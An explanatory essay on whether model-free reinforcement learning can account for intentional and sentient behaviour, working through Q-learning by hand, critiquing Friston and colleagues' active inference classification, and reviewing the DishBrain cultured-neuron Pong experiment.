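# Can model-free reinforcement learning explain intentional and sentient behaviour?

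## What does a model-free learner do, and what is in dispute?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns the most reward over time. A model-free program does this without learning to predict what its actions will lead to. Such programs have matched human players at video games, and neuroscientists use closely related mathematics to describe the firing of dopamine neurons in mammals. Researchers disagree about whether such a method could account for purpose or feeling. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, claim that "neither sentient nor intentional behaviour can be explained by reinforcement learning", and they class model-free learners with thermostats as merely reactive. Others hold that learning from reward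 is enough for agency, for some kinds of intention, or for whatever feeling requires. The two sides agree on most of the facts about the algorithms, but differ over what the lack of prediction rules out, and often over what "intentional", "sentient" and "explain" mean.

### States, actions and rewards

In the standard setting, the world moves in steps. At each step the learner registers a state, which is the situation as far as the learner can detect it, and picks an action. The learner then receives a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative, and the world moves to a new state. The usual mathematics assumes that the probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant. A single still from a game of tennis would not be enough, because it does not show which way the ball is travelling. A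 policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The learner's task is to find a policy that yields as much discounted reward as possible, on average, over the long run.

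Much of the later argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, uses the example of making coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because, under a sensible policy, it leads to the drink. A learner therefore needs some way to find out that an action can be worth taking even if it brings no reward of its own.

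### Q-learning by hand

Q-learning is the best-known model-free method. Christopher Watkins devised it in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that it finds the best policy under certain conditions. They describe it as a form of model-free learning that lets agents learn to act well "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

The learner keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry Q(s,a), the Q-value, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. Each time the learner takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it corrects one entry:

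Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action in that state. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, and the learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets the fraction. The quantity in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the target and the old estimate.

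Suppose a learner starts each trial at a place A. It can wait, which gives a certain reward of 0.5 and ends the trial, or walk to B, which gives no reward. The only move from B, "go", leads to food worth 1 and ends the trial. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, with every entry starting at 0, and suppose the learner is forced to walk to B on the first three trials.

On the first walk, the learner reaches B, whose entry is still 0, so the target for walking is 0 and Q(A,walk) doesn't change. The learner then gets the food, so the target for "go" is 1 and Q(B,go) moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.5. On the second walk, the target for walking is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and Q(A,walk) moves halfway there, from 0 to 0.225.

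| Walk | Target for Q(A,walk) | New Q(A,walk) | Target for Q(B,go) | New Q(B,go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.875 |

With more walks, Q(B,go) approaches 1 and Q(A,walk) approaches 0.9. The food's effect on the values spreads backwards, one state per trial, until it reaches A, where the learner chooses between walking and waiting. Waiting is worth 0.5, so a learner that has learned this value and always picks the higher entry would still wait after three walks, when Q(A,walk) is 0.45. A fourth walk raises Q(A,walk) to about 0.62, and from then on the learner walks to B.

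The walks had to be forced for a reason. If the learner had begun by waiting once, Q(A,wait) would have gone to 0.25 while Q(A,walk) stood at 0, and a learner that always took the better-rated action would have waited for ever and never found the food. Watkins and Dayan's proof accordingly requires that the learner try every action in every state again and again without end. It also requires rewards of limited size and a learning rate that shrinks over time, slowly enough for learning not to stall and fast enough for random noise to average out. Given all that, the table converges on the true values with probability 1. (The fixed rate of 0.5 does no harm above only because nothing in the example is random.)

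### What a Q-value leaves out

A Q-value predicts how much reward will come but not what will happen. The value of 0.9 for walking is equally consistent with food worth 1 one step later, an immediate reward of 0.9, or a coin toss at B that gives a reward of 2 or nothing. If the food were replaced with water of the same worth, every number in the table would stay the same. The finished table doesn't record that walking leads to B or that B has food.

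The learner does not look ahead when it applies the update rule, even though the rule contains the next state s′ and a maximum over a′. The world supplies s′, so the learner has already arrived at B when it looks up B's entry. Once it has made the correction, it can discard the record of the step. Consequences therefore change the table only after they have occurred. When the trained learner chooses at A, it compares two numbers without using any representation of B or of the food.

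This behaviour involves more than a reflex but less than foresight. The learner gives up a sure 0.5 for a walk that earns no reward itself, and an observer would naturally say it goes to B for the food. That description is fair in one respect, since the learner walks only because food followed walking in the past and its stored value for walking now predicts a high return. Friston and colleagues define reactive behaviour as behaviour with no anticipation of its future *sensory* consequences. The word "sensory" matters because a Q-learner does anticipate an amount of reward. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether such a limited forecast can support words like "purpose".

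### Networks in place of the table

A table is impractical for large problems. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and a learner can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a many-layered neural network that takes raw input, such as the pixels of a screen, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. The training target is still the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training slightly adjusts the network's many connection strengths to move its output towards the target, instead of overwriting one table entry. Since all inputs share those connections, a correction made for one screen also changes the estimates for similar screens, including ones the network has never seen. This lets the network estimate values in new situations, but it also means the guarantee no longer holds, because Watkins and Dayan's proof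 assumes a look-up table. They note that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways.

Linton, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, recall that the AI company DeepMind brought a DQN to human-level play on Atari games in 2015. They say that when the network plays *Space Invaders*, it learns only a mapping from the pixels on the screen to the buttons to press. Engineers don't give it a separate component for recognising objects or judging distance. Their description of the network's inputs and outputs is accurate, but only examining trained networks can settle what forms between them during training, and whether it could include something like a map.

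Policy-gradient methods drop the estimates of value, at least in their simplest version, and adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable numbers θ (theta), which fix the probability π(a|s,θ) of each action in each state. After a trial the learner changes them by the rule

θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s,θ)

where G is the discounted reward that followed the action, and the term after it is the direction of change in θ that makes the same action more likely next time. Actions with a good sequel become more probable in proportion to how good the sequel was. Take the choice at A again, with a policy that begins at even odds and keeps one adjustable preference for each option. If the learner walks and finds the food, G is 0.9, and with α at 0.5 the probability of walking rises from 50% to about 61%. If it waits instead, G is 0.5, and the probability of waiting rises to about 56%. Both choices strengthen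 themselves, walking does so by more, and over many trials walking tends to win.

A learner that stores only a policy holds less information than one with a Q-table. It has a tendency to walk but no estimate of what walking is worth. (Many working systems combine the two approaches by using a learned value estimate to train a policy.) The difference matters for the dispute because an argument that Q-values give a learner some grasp of its future does not apply to a learner without them. Friston and colleagues' reactive class includes both kinds of learner, since they extend it from look-up tables to state-action policies in general.

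### What a model adds

A model-based learner also learns from reward, but it records how the world works and uses that record to choose. Linton and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who imagined an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head, which it could use to try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. In the example, one walk would be enough to learn that walking leads from A to B with a reward of 0, and that going on from B leads to food with a reward of 1. From this, the learner can work out that walking from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. After the same walk, the Q-learner's entry was still 0.

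This faster learning depends on an accurate model. If the first walk was a fluke and food lies beyond B on only one trip in ten, walking is worth 0.09 on average, far less than waiting. A learner relying on a model built from that one trip would still estimate its value at 0.9. Watkins and Dayan likewise criticise methods that treat the current model as accurate, which they say is a drawback early in learning. Model-free learning is useful when a good model is hard to obtain.

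In "model-free", "model" means a model that predicts the next state. Linton and colleagues write mainly about vision, where the word often means a reconstruction of the current scene, including the distance to every surface. A robot with an excellent depth map can still be a model-free learner, provided that it uses the map only as a richer description of its present state and not to predict the next one.

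The border between model-free and model-based learners is not perfectly sharp. Watkins and Dayan point out that a Q-learner that stores its past steps can apply the update to each of them more than once. If it replays the same steps without limit, its table ends up with the values that a planner would calculate from a model built on the same experience. They conclude that the methods lie on a continuum. Some programs also combine the two, learning from both real steps and steps that a learned model generates.

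The claim about sentient and intentional behaviour is worded to cover all reinforcement learning, although a model-based learner does work out the consequences of its actions. The examples of reinforcement learning that Friston and colleagues give, Q-learning and deep Q-learning, are model-free, and the claim is most plausible when limited to model-free methods. Psychologists who study animals distinguish habits from goal-directed actions, and Haas reports that researchers commonly link habits with model-free learning and goal-directed actions with model-based learning. Experiments can therefore bear on the dispute, since there are tests for telling a habit from an action that depends on its goal.

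### "Intentional", "sentient" and "explain"

In everyday speech, an intentional act is one done on purpose, unlike tripping or sneezing. Philosophers also use "intentionality" as a technical term for the way thoughts are *about* things, as a belief that it is raining is about the rain. A model-free learner could well be intentional in only one of these senses. Someone might argue that Q(B,go) is about future reward, because it tracks future reward and the learner's choices depend on it, and still deny that anything in the table amounts to a purpose. Friston and colleagues call behaviour intentional when planning steers it towards a specified end state. That is much closer to acting on purpose than to aboutness, but it also requires planning.

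Acting on purpose might require less than that. Haas defends a theory of desire on which an organism desires something when its brain assigns reward or expected value to it, below the level of deliberate judgement. Her theory is about organisms, and extending it to a table of numbers would take further argument. But Q-learning estimates expected value, and an organism could assign a high value to something without a model of how to get it. If acting on purpose means acting on such desires, lacking a model seems much less of a problem than it does on Friston's definition.

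The meanings of "sentient" differ more widely. In most writing about animals and ethics, a sentient being is one that can feel, especially pleasure or pain. Friston and colleagues use the word for behaviour guided by planning over its sensory consequences. They chose their definitions to give the terms a precise meaning inside a mathematical model, and they say it remains to be seen whether subjective experience can be treated the same way. So even a conclusive demonstration that Q-learning never produces sentient behaviour in their sense would not settle whether a Q-learner could feel anything. That would take the further premise that feeling requires a model of what one's actions will bring about. Some people believe this, but it is a claim about feeling, and analysing the algorithm cannot establish it.

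Of the three words, "explain" is the least conspicuous and probably causes the most trouble. In a modest sense, a method explains a behaviour if a system built that way shows the same behaviour. Engineers have reason to like this standard. *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (van Gerven, 2017) defends building artificial brains as a way to understand real ones, on the principle that a complex system is easier to understand by assembling it than by taking it apart. By this standard, the table above explains why an animal might pass up a small reward and walk to B.

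A planner would make the same choice, so reproducing the behaviour is little evidence of which mechanism an animal uses. Van Gerven sets out the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr made standard: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. A barn owl, for example, has to locate prey by sound. It does this by comparing when the sound reaches each ear, and brainstem cells that respond to coinciding signals carry out the comparison. A Q-learner and a planner at A face the same problem and make the same choice, but they differ at the second level, in how they reach it. We can't tell which method a well-trained animal uses by watching it walk to B.

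Dopamine neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected, and Haas reports that a model-free learning rule closely describes the pattern of their responses. The rule uses a prediction error much like the one in square brackets in the Q-learning update. This is good evidence that brains compute something similar, but weaker evidence that they work without a model, because an animal could use such an error signal and also plan. Haas also notes that one can drop the assumption that the brain literally runs these algorithms and keep them as a useful framework for thinking about choice, though this falls well short of identifying a mechanism.

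An explanation of animal behaviour by reward learning is also incomplete without an account of what serves as reward in the animal. A programmer writes the reward into a program, but a rat gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to assign value to them by some process of its own. Juechems and Summerfield named this problem the paradox of reward, and Haas describes the debate over it as unsettled.

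On the most demanding reading of "explain", model-free learning is sufficient for intentions or feelings, so anything that learns this way would have them. Stated this simply, the claim is hard to believe, because the learner in the example is a complete model-free learner and consists of three numbers and a rule for changing them. Those who think reward learning suffices for agency or feeling must have a richer system in mind. They need to say what else that system contains, and whether the learning or those additions account for the agency or feeling.

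Van Gerven, following the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, adds that Marr's levels omit how a system acquired its abilities. This omission is serious for model-free learning because "model-free" describes the training method rather than the system it produces. The difference hardly matters for a table, since training can only fill in the entries. But a large network can learn other things. If training on reward alone gave a network some internal means of working out consequences, model-free learning would explain how that foresight arose, even though the foresight itself was not model-free.

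## Why do Friston and colleagues say it explains only reactive behaviour?

The claim comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent has a generative model, meaning a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce the agent's observations. The agent uses the model to infer the state of the world, and it acts to keep its observations close to those that are likely under the model. The modeller represents a goal such as finding food as a built-in expectation of finding it, rather than by attaching a reward to food, and the agent acts to make that expectation come true. Friston and colleagues sort behaviour into three kinds according to what the model contributes to the choice of action.

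### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

In active inference, a reactive system such as a thermostat acts only to produce the sensation it predicts for the present. A sentient system plans by considering the sensory consequences of its options, and an intentional system also plans towards a particular end state. That end state must be a hidden state of the world, as the agent's model represents it, not just an observation the agent prefers.

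| Behaviour | How the agent selects an action | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Takes the stored response to the present state | Highest table entry, or a state-action policy | Thermostats, Q-learners |
| Sentient | Compares the predicted consequences of its options | σ(−G) | Perhaps insects and cultured neurons |
| Intentional | Also rules out moves that cut off the end state | σ(−G − H) | Perhaps mammals |

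Friston and colleagues also classify KL control as reactive. This engineering method selects the action whose anticipated states come closest to a preferred set. Since this requires prediction, a lack of prediction can't be the only thing that makes behaviour reactive in their scheme. They say KL control selects actions automatically, with no uncertainty about the current state, which suggests that handling uncertainty is part of what they mean by sentient behaviour.

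Some active inference agents are also reactive. *Born to act*, a paper on desire and deferred action that uses the theory, distinguishes "merely reflexive" active inference from the kind that plans. Bacteria are an example of the reflexive kind. Signals pass straight from a bacterium's receptors to its molecular motor, so it cannot delay its response. Classing an agent under one theory or the other therefore does not establish which kind of behaviour it shows.

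### How the agent scores its options

For sentient behaviour, the agent chooses by the rule

P(u) = σ(−G(u))

where u is a course of action and G(u) is its expected free energy, a score on which lower is better. The function σ, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities by making the chance of each option proportional to e^(−G). (Active inference texts call u a "policy", although it is a particular course of action and not, as in reinforcement learning, a rule that covers every state.) In its simplest form the score is

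G(u) = D_KL[Q(o|u) ‖ P(o|c)] − E[ln Q(o|s,u)]

The term D_KL is the risk, which measures how far the observations o that the agent predicts under u differ from those it prefers. The modeller specifies these preferences as the probabilities P(o|c). The rest of the formula is the ambiguity, which measures how unpredictable the observations are on average even when the agent knows the hidden state s that produces them.

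Suppose an agent can open one of two boxes, and its preferred distribution over outcomes is 0.8 for food and 0.2 for an empty box. The left box always holds food, and the right box holds food half the time. For the left box, the risk is ln(1/0.8), about 0.22, and the ambiguity is zero. For the right box, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), also about 0.22, but the ambiguity is ln 2, about 0.69. The totals are 0.22 and 0.92, so under a softmax the agent is twice as likely to open the left box as the right.

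A reward maximiser would rank the boxes in the same order. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), value in active inference is the log probability of the outcomes an agent prefers. By that definition, food is worth ln 0.8, or −0.22, and an empty box is worth ln 0.2, or −1.61. The average reward is then −0.22 for the left box and −0.92 for the right, which are the two values of G with the sign reversed.

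The match is exact because this agent knows which state each choice leads to and has nothing left to learn. When an agent is uncertain, G is lower for actions that would tell it more about the hidden states. Friston and colleagues' full formula also lowers G for actions that would help the agent learn how the world works. Basic Q-learning has no counterpart to this preference for informative actions.

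### Working back from the goal

Intentional behaviour adds a cost H to the rule:

P(u) = σ(−G(u) − H(u))

The agent computes H by what Friston and colleagues call inductive planning:

1. It marks the intended state.
2. It adds every state from which some action can lead to a marked state, counting only transitions whose probability exceeds a small threshold.
3. It repeats this until the marked set includes its own current state. The number of rounds is the length of the shortest path.
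4. It goes back to the set as it stood one round earlier. Any next state outside that set is off the shortest path, and it receives a high cost.
5. H(u) is the cost the agent expects from u, given where u is likely to take it. The agent acts and then starts again from its new state.

In a corridor of five cells, an agent starts in cell 2, has its goal in cell 5, and can step left, step right or stay. The marked set starts as {5} and grows to {4, 5}, {3, 4, 5} and then {2, 3, 4, 5}, reaching the agent after three rounds. The agent's next state must therefore lie in {3, 4, 5}, the set from the round before, and only a step right takes it there. A penalty of 10 on the other moves would make each of them about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the step right, than it would be without the penalty.

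The calculation takes little computing power because it determines only whether a state can lead to the goal in the time available, not how good each state is. Friston and colleagues accept that it suits only cases where the possible moves are reliably known and the goal is precisely stated. Where several moves remain eligible, the agent uses G to choose among them.

Backward induction predates active inference. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess and say that many model-based reinforcement learning algorithms rely on it. Friston and colleagues say that their version differs from the ordinary one because it supplies constraints on G instead of a complete solution. The computation does differ, but that hardly means reinforcement learning cannot work back from a goal.

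### What the simulations compared

Friston and colleagues began with a simplified game of Pong, modelled on an experiment in which cultured neurons steered a paddle. A ball moves diagonally around a 5 × 6 grid, and the agent can move a one-unit-wide paddle along the bottom. It receives 30 on-off signals, one for each square. When it misses the ball, all the signals become random. The researchers supplied 40 hidden states that follow one another in a fixed loop, and the agent had to learn which signals go with which state.

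This agent learned that missing the ball leads to states with unpredictable signals. Such states have a high expected free energy, so it moved the paddle to avoid them, even though it had no built-in preference for hitting the ball. It missed the ball until about step 150, then managed rallies of one to seven hits within 512 steps, about two minutes of simulated play.

On an 8 × 4 grid the ball travels further sideways and comes back sooner. The agent planned only a short way ahead and could avoid a miss only when it was imminent, which was often too late. Its rallies lasted one to four hits. Friston and colleagues then supplied intended states, in which the paddle meets the ball, and ran the harder game again. The new agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three.

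In the maze, the agent senses only whether its current square is white or black, and it finds black squares unpleasantly surprising. It first explored for 256 steps with no target, choosing squares it had not yet visited because they offered the most information. The modellers then gave it a location to reach. With a strong preference for white squares, it took a permitted route of about 20 steps, but with a weak preference it cut across one black square. This shows that intended states and ordinary preferences can jointly determine a route. However, the modellers report no navigation by an agent without an intended state, so the result does not help compare sentient agents with intentional ones.

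The Tower of Hanoi gives the clearest contrast. An agent must move four coloured balls one at a time among three towers, which allow 360 arrangements, to match a target. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. The agent with preferences over observations alone solved only problems that needed four moves or fewer. It judged each move by how closely the result resembled the target, which is a poor guide when the solution requires taking apart an arrangement that already looks nearly right. The agent with an intended arrangement solved all 100. Both looked one step forward, but the second agent's backward marking reached as far as 64 moves and took milliseconds.

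These results clearly demonstrate that H improves an active inference agent, but they provide no evidence about what reinforcement learning can't do, because Friston and colleagues didn't run a Q-learner or DQN on any of the three tasks.

### An exclusion by definition

The sentence that rules out reinforcement learning stands in the introduction to the preprint of December 2023, where it begins "Crucially, we show that". With no reinforcement learner in the simulations, the support has to come mostly from the definitions. (There is a separate argument about the cultured neurons, which turns on whether anyone can know what such cells find rewarding.)

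Friston, Salvatori and colleagues worded the abstract more cautiously in *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, the version that *Neural Computation* published in 2025. The preprint's abstract describes neuronal networks learning structured behaviour "in the absence of reward or reinforcement". The journal's abstract drops that phrase and describes networks that reorganise their activity in "structured information landscapes". It also replaces the statement that the cultures "spontaneously learn to play Pong" with one about improved gameplay in a simplified version of the game. Neither abstract contains the sentence about reinforcement learning, so the rewording doesn't show whether they still hold that view, and it is safest to attribute it only to the preprint.

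For model-free methods, the conclusion does follow from the definitions, since a Q-learner does not plan using predicted observations. But this reasoning concerns how the learner selects its actions, and leaves open which actions it might come to perform.

The wider claim, about reinforcement learning in general, is harder to defend because it also covers model-based methods, which Friston and colleagues describe as choosing actions "after simulating possible futures". One of the two works they cite for reinforcement learning's success at Atari games has "Planning with a Learned Model" in its title. If they replied that only an agent that minimises G, including ambiguity, counts as sentient, their claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient behaviour would mean little more than that reinforcement learning is not active inference.

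For intentional behaviour, Friston and colleagues draw a different contrast. Reinforcement learning defines goals through a reward function, whereas inductive planning defines them directly among the hidden states. But the standard decision problem, as Da Costa and colleagues describe it, attaches rewards to states, so a reward of 1 for the intended state and 0 for every other state specifies the same goal. Somebody has to choose the goal in both cases. Friston and colleagues say that modellers usually set the intended states by hand, though an agent can also learn them. They compare the Pong set-up to telling a child what others expect of her.

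They also write of the Pong agent that "no reward or cost is being optimised", but their own diagram of the method assigns a high cost to ineligible states and calls H the inductive cost. Later work brings the method even closer to reward. *From pixels to planning* (2024) sets up inductive planning by specifying the events that bring a reward, and its journal version describes an agent that expects to be on a path to a "preferred or rewarded event". In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), the inductive cost gives each state a number that reflects its distance from the goal. In reinforcement learning, a function that scores every state by its prospects has long been called a value function.

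Friston and colleagues write that a baby could not act intentionally "by definition", because it lacks a precise model of hidden states and any mechanism for specifying intended ones. They say the same of an "unexplainable neural network". Yet most people would say that a baby who reaches for a rattle is trying to get it, even if they learned that its model of the world was imprecise. If the definition is meant to capture the everyday idea of acting on purpose, the baby looks like a counterexample. If it is a technical term for one kind of planning, the baby is no problem, but a Q-learner that fails to meet the definition may still have purposes in the everyday sense.

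### A goal that stays put

A reactive learner can find the shortest path to a fixed goal. In one example, a Q-learner starts in a maze, 12 steps from a goal that never moves. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other step earns 0, γ is 0.9, and the Q-learner has trained until the values in its table have settled. A step towards the goal leaves 11 more to take, so its value is 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. Staying put leaves 12, which gives 0.9¹², about 0.282, and a step away leaves 13, which gives 0.9¹³, about 0.254. The highest value always belongs to a step towards the goal, so the Q-learner follows the same shortest path as an inductive planner.

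In this special case, the table even contains the distance to the goal. The best entry at a point d steps away is 0.9^(d−1), so anyone who knows γ can work out from an entry of 0.314 that the goal is 12 steps away, the same number that the backward marking gives. Both calculations also pass information about the goal backward. Inductive planning does this through a model before the agent moves, while Q-learning does it through the table over many actual journeys, as in the walk to B.

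The two agents behave differently only when the goal moves. The planner marks a different state as the goal and repeats its calculation, which takes milliseconds. The Q-learner keeps heading for the old place until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the values that lead it there. It must then find the new place and learn a new set of values. Psychologists use the same principle to test whether animals act on goals, by changing what an action leads to or what its outcome is worth.

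The Tower of Hanoi problems had varying targets, so a plain Q-table would do badly on them. A programmer could fix this by making the target part of the state, which gives 360 × 360 = 129,600 combinations of arrangement and target, few enough to train on. Watkins and Dayan's proof implies that this table would eventually give a best next move for every combination, however many moves remained. The table would still be reactive by definition, and it would outperform the sentient agent that stalled at five moves.

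Da Costa and colleagues prove a more general result about when active inference and reward maximisation lead to the same actions. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function, and that it prefers the trajectories with the most reward. Standard active inference can then match the reward-maximising choices when it plans one step ahead, but not further. A newer, recursive form called sophisticated inference can match them over any finite number of steps.

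An example with rewards shows why the number of steps matters. An agent can either take a sure reward of 0.6 or cross a hall into one of two rooms, each equally likely. Food worth 1 is behind the left door in one room and the right door in the other. A planner that scores fixed sequences of moves gives "cross, then open the left door" a value of 0.5, and the same for the right door, so it takes the 0.6. A planner that can see which room it is in before choosing a door values crossing at 1. The trained Q-learner also chooses to cross, because its table has a separate entry for each door in each room. With γ at 0.9, its entry for crossing is 0.9, still above 0.6. An agent without foresight can therefore act better than one that plans only fixed sequences of moves.

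### Uncertainty and exploration

Friston and colleagues could best reply that tasks with a known layout and a fixed goal leave out what active inference is for. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* contrasts planning in active inference, which depends on functionals of beliefs about states, with reinforcement learning, which uses value functions of states. A value function assigns a number to a state, while a functional of beliefs assigns a number to a whole probability distribution over states. It can therefore score certainty that the food is on the left differently from an even chance of left or right. An agent that scores its beliefs this way can choose an action solely because it would reveal where the food is.

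*Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) includes the comparison with Q-learning that the later preprint lacks. The comparison uses a 3 × 3 version of FrozenLake, a standard test problem in which the agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a frisbee while avoiding a hole. The frisbee is on square 6 or 8, and the hole is on the other. Reaching the frisbee scores 100. The table gives average scores over 500 episodes, for a frisbee that stays in place and for one that swaps places with the hole five times.

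| Agent | Frisbee stays | Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves that taper off | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian model-based reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |

When the frisbee first moved, the reinforcement learners did poorly for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. Planning alone does not explain the difference, because the Bayesian learner also planned with a model and scored no better than the Q-learners. The active inference agent differed because the modellers had built a hidden variable into its model, with one value for each of the two layouts. It could therefore infer from one fall into the hole that the layout had changed. The Bayesian learner had no such variable, so it needed enough new evidence to outweigh all it had gathered for the old location,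 which took longer with each swap.

Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian learner might do as well with further design choices. A Q-learner probably could too, if its state included what it had found on the previous episode. With enough experience of both layouts, it would learn a set of values for each and switch between them after a single fall. The experiment is good evidence for building the right uncertainty into an agent, but weaker evidence about what reward learning can't achieve.

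The results without any reward favour active inference more clearly. With every reward set to zero, the Q-learner went in a circle until time ran out. The active inference agent kept exploring and reached the frisbee 44% of the time, and the Bayesian learner also explored and reached it 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning researchers often deal with the Q-learner's problem by giving the learner a bonus for novelty or information. Sajid and colleagues object that such a bonus is not part of maximising a given reward signal, which is how they define reinforcement learning. They are right on that strict definition, but their objection is about where the bonus comes from. Even with a bonus, a model-free learner has no model of what its actions lead to.

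Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that the two approaches have much in common. When they set preferences to match the rewards, the Bayesian learner and the active inference agent behaved almost identically. They write that one can read a reward function as a log preference, or the reverse, and that reinforcement learning is a limiting case of active inference with uncertainty removed. These similarities fit poorly with the view that only active inference can explain sentient behaviour.

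### Is active inference a theory of agency?

Showing that Q-learning lacks something would not show that active inference supplies it. In a comment on *AI and Agency*, a Brains Blog interview with Friston, the reader Wolfgang Stegemann argues that nothing could falsify the free energy principle, from which active inference derives. According to Stegemann, Friston regards the principle as a mathematical truth and says that only the models built on it make testable predictions. Stegemann calls this a way of shielding the theory. The separation seems reasonable, since physicists treat some of their own principles the same way. But if thermostats and bacteria fit the principle as well as planners do, fitting it can't show that a system is sentient or intentional. Researchers would need to compare a specific model, such as choice by σ(−G), with a specific rival, such as a Q-learner, on the same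 behaviour.

Describing an animal's behaviour well with a generative model does not by itself show that the animal's brain contains one. The Brains Blog's *Response to Karl Friston*, which defends the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), says that any explanation of cognition by generative models has to idealise the mind and brain. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a forum post that defends the principle against a critic, nevertheless calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it can't yet handle how inference and decision depend on context. The post adds that Newtonian mechanics is doomed in the same sense and still useful.

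Stegemann also complains that the theory presupposes goals without explaining where they come from. This is fair of the Pong and Hanoi simulations, where the modellers wrote in the intended states, but active inference can offer a partial answer. In another experiment, Sajid and colleagues gave agents no initial preferences and let them form some from the outcomes they kept meeting. Some agents repeatedly fell into the hole and came to prefer holes, while others kept ending up at the frisbee and came to prefer that. One agent, which had to learn about the lake and its own preferences together, explored at first and after five trials went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success because the agent settled into a consistent way of behaving. It plans its route around a preference that nobody wrote in, although which preference it acquired depended on where it happened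 to end up.

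## Did neurons in a dish do something that reward learning cannot explain?

Friston and colleagues' second argument against reinforcement learning rests on an experiment with living neurons. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) reported that neurons on an electronic chip, a system they called DishBrain, learned within minutes to play a simple version of Pong. Brett Kagan, the first author, works at Cortical Labs, an Australian biotechnology company, and Friston was a co-author. Friston and colleagues later argued that reward learning cannot explain the result, because nobody knows how to reward a dish of neurons.

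### Pong on an electrode array

The team used cortical cells from mouse embryos and human cortical neurons it had grown from stem cells. It spread between 800,000 and a million cells over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes, which can stimulate neurons and record their firing. The electrodes were the cells' only contact with the game.

Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated how near it was, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall. Every 10 milliseconds, software counted the firing in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up if one set was more active and down if the other was. The software also scaled each region's activity towards a common level, because a culture with one set more active than the other would otherwise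 have driven the paddle to one end. Nothing else in the software adapted during play, so any learning had to take place in the cells.

After a miss, the eight electrodes delivered 150-millivolt pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, at 75 millivolts, the same voltage as the ball signal, and play continued. Active inference implies that the cells should act to avoid input they cannot predict, which they could do in this game only by hitting the ball.

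### How much the cells improved

Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes and compared the first 5 minutes of each with the last 15. Their main measure was average rally length, the average number of hits before a miss.

| Group | Sessions | Source | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes (t = 10.44) |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes (t = 6.15) |
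| Chips with liquid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| Computer simulation with a randomly moving paddle | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

The t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size. By that calculation, the average improvement was about 0.9 standard deviations for the human cells and 0.6 for the mouse cells, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varied between sessions. Both effects are sizeable, but they measure how consistently the cells improved, not how well they played.

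In the first five minutes, the human cultures did worse than the chips without cells, so they had more room to improve, but by the end they beat every control group. The p-value for their improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Other checks also suggest that the neurons learned something. Electrically inactive kidney cells did not improve. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but played no better than the other controls, so extra movement does not explain the longer rallies. However, the cultures showed no robust improvement from one day to the next and seemed to learn the game again in each session.

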